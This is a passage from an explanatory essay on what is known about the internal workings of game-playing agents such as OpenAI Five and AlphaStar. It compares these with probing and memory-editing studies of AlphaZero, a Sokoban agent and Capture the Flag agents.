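The doubled limit is close to AlphaStar's limit against MaNa, so the result supports the critics' suspicion that speed affected which strategies the January agents learned. It doesn't show that speed was a disadvantage against people, because the test opponents were other agents, which can respond to very fast unit control in ways a human can't.

The largest single effect came from letting AlphaStar's value estimate use the opponent's observations during training, information the agent never had in a real game. This raised the agents' win rate against a fixed group of opponents from 22% to 82%. Training assigns credit to actions by comparing their results with the value estimate. Suppose an opponent secretly prepares a dangerous attack in half of all games, and the agent wins 20% of those and 80% of the others. Without the hidden information, the expected win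 rate is 50% in every game, so a win in a game without the attack looks 50 points better than expected and the agent's actions get too much credit. With the hidden information, the expected win rate for that game is 80%, and the win is only 20 points better than expected.

The agent still had to play from its own observations, but training could evaluate its actions more accurately. This probably helped the agent learn which actions work when the opponent's plans are unknown. The experiment doesn't show whether the finished policy infers those plans from what it has scouted or plays in a way that is safe against most of them.

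### The 128 leftover parameters

All these experiments changed the training. The closest thing in OpenAI's papers to an intervention on the finished network was accidental. While investigating a failed surgery, a developer found that setting one group of 128 parameters to zero made OpenAI Five play better. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one.

The parameters were left over from an abandoned idea. Early in the project, OpenAI picked one of four team-spirit values at random for each training game and gave the network a 128-number embedding that identified the value. The developers soon gave up on this, but their surgery tools couldn't easily remove parameters, so they left one of the four embeddings permanently switched on.

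From then on, the network received the same 128 numbers, $E$, at every step, alongside its real observations about the game as a whole, $g_r$. The next layer multiplied both by learned weights and added a bias $B$, a list of constants:

$$W_r\,g_r + W_E\,E + B.$$

The first term changes with the game, but $W_E E$ is always the same. It can therefore be merged with the bias:

$$B' = W_E\,E + B.$$

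A network without the 128 numbers but with the bias $B'$ would give the same outputs, so the developers thought leaving the numbers in was harmless. Setting $E$ to zero changes the bias from $B'$ back to $B$, which shifts the layer's output by the same amount in every game situation.

Nothing in this arithmetic makes zero special. The developers also changed the 128 numbers in random directions, and every such change made the agent worse, as expected in a network whose parameters have adapted to one another. Only moving them toward zero helped, and Berner and colleagues write that they don't know why.

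The results suggest why training had missed the improvement. The altered agent won more often but collected about the same shaped reward, which was what training optimized. The reward may therefore have differed slightly from the goal of winning. That doesn't explain why zero was better. Embeddings often start out as small random numbers, so perhaps moving toward zero undid some harmful drift during training. OpenAI could have checked this guess against earlier saved versions.

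The effect was small. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of a little over 1 point on OpenAI's skill scale, less than the typical difference between identical training runs. Berner and colleagues don't give the number of games, and after only 100 games, a 55% win rate could easily be luck. Random changes consistently harmed performance, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but that doesn't show what the altered agent did differently.

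To find out, the developers could have given both versions the same recorded games and looked for the moments when their action probabilities differed most. If the altered version had been more likely to leave a fight and attack a building, for example, they could have tried to trace that change back through the network.

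## Why so little is known of their internal workings, and what work on other game agents shows

Researchers have since done this kind of tracing in other game agents. They found many human chess concepts in a program that had taught itself the game, and they edited a puzzle-solving agent's memory to make it take a longer route. None of these studies examined OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, but they show what such work can find and what it requires, which makes it easier to judge why so little of it exists for the two agents.

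### Human concepts in a chess network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely through self-play. Its network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities and an expected result, and a search program uses these outputs to compare possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts inside the network, such as check and king safety.

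This was fairly convenient in chess because conventional engines already contain formulas for many such concepts. The researchers took some from the engine Stockfish and wrote 116 of their own. They calculated the concepts for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then trained linear probes, decoders that can only compute weighted sums, to recover each concept from the internal state of every layer in many saved versions of the network.

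They also trained probes on the bare board and on an untrained network, and these mostly did badly. For many concepts, probes on the network being trained improved sharply after about 32,000 of its million training steps. So training had made the concepts easier to read. OpenAI Five's decoders had no raw-observation baseline, which would have tested whether the same was true there.

The researchers then asked what the network's expected result depends on. They approximated it with a formula that knows only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens:

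$$\hat v = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Here $d_Q$ is how many more queens the player has than the opponent, $w_Q$ is the weight of a queen, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. After 128,000 training steps, the weights relative to a pawn were close to the values chess players use, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. OpenAI could have fitted a similar formula to OpenAI Five's win-probability estimate, using gold, towers and living heroes.

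The probes explained the earlier layers much better than the later ones. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, and most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to predict from the network's activity. The researchers acknowledge that a successful probe shows only a correlation.

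Researchers trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the resulting networks played the Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which Black has two main replies that many players consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two strongly preferred the alternative. Someone who had studied only one of these networks might have thought it had discovered which reply was better.

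### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for new ones in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another. For each position, they looked for a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that scored the network's internal state higher along the better-rated line than along the other. Each set is a candidate concept without a name or description.

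To filter out useless candidates, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. In an earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers also amplified concepts inside AlphaZero, which improved its play on matching puzzles.

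Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

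Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange, quiet moves from AlphaZero. The researchers had checked for such general learning in the program by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters, because all four studied the concepts.

Even the researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for one of their concepts had in common. They describe it roughly as placing pieces better and exploiting weaknesses, ideas grandmasters already knew. A concept can evidently help a player before anyone has a good name for it. TLO and MaNa also thought they had learned something from AlphaStar, and DeepMind could have tested them in much the same way, by stopping replays and asking them what the agent would build next.

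### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues changed their Sokoban agent's plans while the network was carrying them out, which neither chess study set out to do. Sokoban players can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible to solve. The agent's memory is also conveniently laid out, with three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square of the board.

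The researchers trained probes to read two things from the numbers for a square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Drawn on the board as arrows, the forecasts formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves at the start, the arrows matched its later moves more closely, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

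To find out whether the arrows guided the agent, they built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type, three boxes stand next to their targets, and the player can push the fourth box to its target either way. The agent normally takes the short route. Let $g$ be the 32 numbers for a square and $w_k$ the probe's weights for answer $k$, such as "right". The probe's score for that answer is $w_k \cdot g$. The researchers replaced $g$ with $g + w_k$, which changes the score to

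$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

The added term is always positive, so the edit strengthens the probe's "right" reading, but that doesn't show whether the agent then behaves differently.

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the first push along the long route to the square where the box stood. They repeated the first edit at every step and the second until the box left its square. They did not change the board that the agent observed. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights. They used 200 levels of each type, made by reflecting and rotating 25 originals.

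| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The comparison matters because random edits to the agent's memory were often enough to send it the long way round. Edits using the probes' weights worked much better, so the arrows did correspond to something that guided the agent. Neither OpenAI paper reports such a test for the tower forecasts.

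*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* compares how well a similar agent's behaviour could be forecast with how well it could be controlled. The first column below gives the F1 score of each forecast. The second shows how often an edit produced the intended behaviour, and the third shows the success rate when an edit counts as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked.

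| What the probe forecast | F1 score | Control, average | Control, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The task in the third row is the most similar to forecasting which tower OpenAI Five will attack. The probe predicted the next box fairly well, but editing the memory to make the agent choose a different box rarely worked. OpenAI's decoders had similar F1 scores, so those scores aren't evidence that anyone could have used the forecasts to control the heroes.

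The same study also complicates another part of the test imagined for OpenAI Five, measuring how long an edit lasted. On an almost empty board, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed it but switched to a simpler route when the editing stopped. If OpenAI Five's heroes turned toward a new tower and soon turned back, that would not prove that they had no plan, because they might have followed one and then replaced it with a better one.

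The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few moves of a level, although every step carried a small penalty. When the researchers made it wait for six steps before starting, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. The circling had apparently given the network more time to work out its moves, though a spectator watching a replay could easily have mistaken it for indecision.

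### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then studied how the network computes its route. They examined the memory's 96 channels directly instead of training probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in one layer, viewed across the whole board. They found that 59 channels recorded where a box or the player would go. One, for example, has high values on squares from which the player will push a box to the right.

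They checked these labels by wiping what the channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute the values from the current observation. Wiping the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

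The researchers then examined the parameters that connect the channels and worked out how a route forms:

- One set of connections marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
- A second set extends the routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prefers to continue in a straight line.
- Walls and other obstacles put negative values at the end of a blocked route. The connections that extend routes also carry these values back along it, which erases the route and lets another take over.
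- When two routes leave a box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

This account also explains why the agent tends to take short routes. Training penalised every step, but the researchers found no sign that the route channels store a route's length or total penalty. The network usually selects a short route because it connects box and target sooner. Someone who knew only the reward and the behaviour would probably have guessed that the network compares lengths.

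The description was accurate enough to be useful. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it could solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found the same main parts in four separately trained networks. But they describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered, and could not label 21 of its 96 channels.

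Interest in this kind of agent began in 2019, when Guez and colleagues showed that it behaved as if it planned. Although several groups worked on the problem, it took about six years from that result to explain the parameters of a network with 1.29 million of them. OpenAI Five has about 120 times as many parameters.

### Agents that play with others

A Sokoban player has no teammates or opponents and can see the whole board. DeepMind had probed agents in a game closer to Dota 2 before AlphaStar played its first match against a professional. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game, where teams try to steal each other's flags and each agent sees only the view from its own position.

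The researchers wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and found that a simple regression could predict the answers to many of them from the agent's internal state. When the question was whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the regression scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by plain self-play, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A single neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag.

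Jaderberg and colleagues also ran a test that would have been useful in the argument over AlphaStar's speed. Their agents hit opponents with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people. The researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents then won less often but still more often than people did, so better aim explained only part of their advantage.

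The Capture the Flag study shows that agents can be probed even when they play fast games with partial information. Fog of war can also allow a test that a fully visible board does not. If a decoder reading OpenAI Five's internal state can locate an enemy hero the agent can't currently see, and does so better than a decoder trained on everything the agent has observed, the network has probably inferred where the hero is. AlphaStar's replays could supply the correct answers for a similar test of whether the agent had inferred what its opponent was building. But the Capture the Flag probes showed only what the agents represented, and the researchers did not report changing an agent's memory to see whether its behaviour changed.

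A small experiment from 2026 suggests that this next step is harder. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to adapt Bush and colleagues' method to two agents in a grid with three corridors. Each agent had its own goal and could learn its partner's only by watching. At the start, a probe on one agent's memory was no better than chance at predicting which corridor its partner would choose. Five steps later, the probe's F1 score was 0.90. But when the author edited the memory to indicate a different corridor, the agent's action probabilities shifted slightly and its route stayed the same.

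The author then tried Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using agents that other researchers had trained. The agents' networks compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers with no map-like layout. Adding the probe's weights for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because the edit didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

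OpenAI Five presents similar problems. Its 4,096 LSTM units have no map-like layout either, and its heroes are controlled by copies of one network, as both agents in the post's grid were. If a decoder reads one hero's memory and correctly predicts what a teammate will do, the hero may have a representation of its teammate's intentions, or the decoder may be picking up what the hero itself would do in the teammate's place. These possibilities are hard to distinguish because what the teammate intends and what the hero would do are nearly the same when both run the same network.

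These failures are only weak evidence that the method can't work in larger games. They come from one person's short project, and the author blames the shape of the networks at least as much as the difficulty of the game.

### Priorities, cost and access

The gap exists partly because OpenAI and DeepMind set out to beat professionals. They reported mostly what was relevant to that goal, such as match results, skill ratings and the training choices that improved them. Berner and colleagues wrote that investigating all the details of OpenAI Five's policy was impractical. That justifies not attempting a full account, but it is a weak reason for leaving out a simple baseline for the decoders.

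A team that wants to win can also look inside its agent. The Capture the Flag team wanted to beat people, and it reported its probes in the main text of its paper. Jaderberg and David Silver worked on both that project and AlphaStar, so DeepMind's StarCraft team had people who knew the method. Silver also co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the Sokoban agent.

Cost explains some omissions much better than others. Training another OpenAI Five with different rewards would have been very expensive, and OpenAI could seldom repeat even its smaller experiments. Probing a finished network is far cheaper. Raiman and colleagues evaluated their decoders on 5,000 self-play games. At 45 minutes each, that comes to

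$$5{,}000 \times 0.75 = 3{,}750 \text{ hours},$$

or about five months of play. OpenAI Five's training took 45,000 years of play, roughly 100,000 times as much. A few thousand more games with an edited hidden state would hardly have added to the bill. Researchers' time was probably scarcer. The Sokoban team inspected 96 channels by hand, and OpenAI Five's LSTM has 43 times as many units.

A simpler obstacle for people outside the companies was that they didn't have the trained parameters. Chess research shows how much this matters. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's parameters, and both studies of it included DeepMind researchers. Other researchers have independently studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same ideas. Bush and colleagues cite evidence from Jenner and colleagues (2024) that its network looks ahead. In Sokoban, researchers could train an agent themselves or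 download one, and Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a network that their group had published the year before.

Lack of access can't explain why OpenAI and DeepMind did so little to study their own agents' internal workings, and the limited tools of 2019 explain only part of it. Linear probes had existed since 2016, and DeepMind was using them on game agents by 2018. Editing a hidden state takes only addition, but it was not yet a standard way to test a probe. The Sokoban researchers took the standard of evidence for their edits from a 2023 study of a network that predicts possible game moves.

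Sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal state with many features, only a few of which are active at a time, became popular for language models around 2023. OpenAI could not have used them in the same way in 2019. They might not have helped anyway, since in the Sokoban network they identified the agent's next action less well than the raw channels. Researchers also have to interpret the features, and *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that going through the 10,000 or more in a typical sparse autoencoder is still manual work.

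The tools also kept improving after 2019. DeepMind published its first concept study of AlphaZero about four years after the program's main paper, and it could presumably have returned to AlphaStar too. Chess had advantages for such a study, including formulas for human concepts, centuries of recorded games and a former world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, as a co-author. StarCraft II also has many recorded games and expert players, but no one had written down its concepts in such a convenient form.

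### Complexity or effort

This evidence can be read in two ways. The first is that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are opaque because they are so complex, and that this complexity would eventually have hindered further research. The later layers of AlphaZero support this view, as do the unlabelled channels in Sokoban and the grandmasters' puzzles that their own discoverers struggled to describe. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) also supports it. In a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level, probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones.

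Language-model researchers have had similar trouble. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of how networks compute something come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 is a much broader task, and its inputs change throughout.

The other explanation is that the agents stayed opaque mainly because few people could study them, and those who could hardly tried. The chess network is larger than either OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, yet researchers could still read a good deal from its early layers. Probing also worked on agents that played Capture the Flag, which has hidden information, teammates and continuous action. Most importantly, the published record doesn't include the simplest tests of OpenAI Five's decoders, so there is no failed attempt to attribute to complexity.

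The second reading is stronger for basic questions, such as whether OpenAI Five's memory holds a target that the current observation doesn't reveal and whether changing it redirects the heroes. OpenAI had what it needed to investigate these questions. The first reading is stronger for a full account of how the network chooses an attack. Researchers have only part of such an account even for the Sokoban agent. The two readings overlap, because a more complex agent takes more effort to study, and people may choose Sokoban or chess because they expect to make progress.

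The Sokoban results show that an agent can learn to make and follow plans without a built-in model of its environment and without being programmed to plan. This removes one reason for doubting that OpenAI Five planned, but it doesn't show that it did. Sokoban rewards planning unusually strongly because mistakes can be permanent, and the agent researchers studied most runs its memory layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in agents without these extra rounds and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent learns to plan in an ordinary environment.

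Plans are also much easier to check in Sokoban. Nothing moves unless the player moves it, so an agent that plans to push a box to the right can usually do so, and the recording shows the push. In Dota 2, the other team interferes. OpenAI's decoders learned from buildings that fell, so an attack that the defenders stopped was labeled as no attack, even if the heroes had been planning it for a minute. Researchers could have used the start of an attack as the label, but they would still have missed any plan that the agent dropped before acting on it.

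The chess results show that self-play can produce concepts that people recognise and others that experts can learn, but they are less informative about strategy over time. AlphaZero has a separate search program that explores continuations, and Schut and colleagues extracted their concepts using the preferred lines it produced. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar chose their actions without such a program, so researchers would need another way to tell which continuations the agents preferred.

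Even without the original parameters, outsiders could begin to test whether so little is known because the game is too complex or because too little effort has been made. DeepMind's code package lets them train a StarCraft II agent on human games, and that training alone made DeepMind's own agents better than most players. They could probe such an agent for its next building or attack, compare the results with probes on the raw observations, and then edit its memory. If careful attempts kept failing, complexity would look like the better explanation. Success would show that the game itself was not the obstacle, but it would not show how AlphaStar's final agents chose their strategies, since those agents had gone through weeks of further training.
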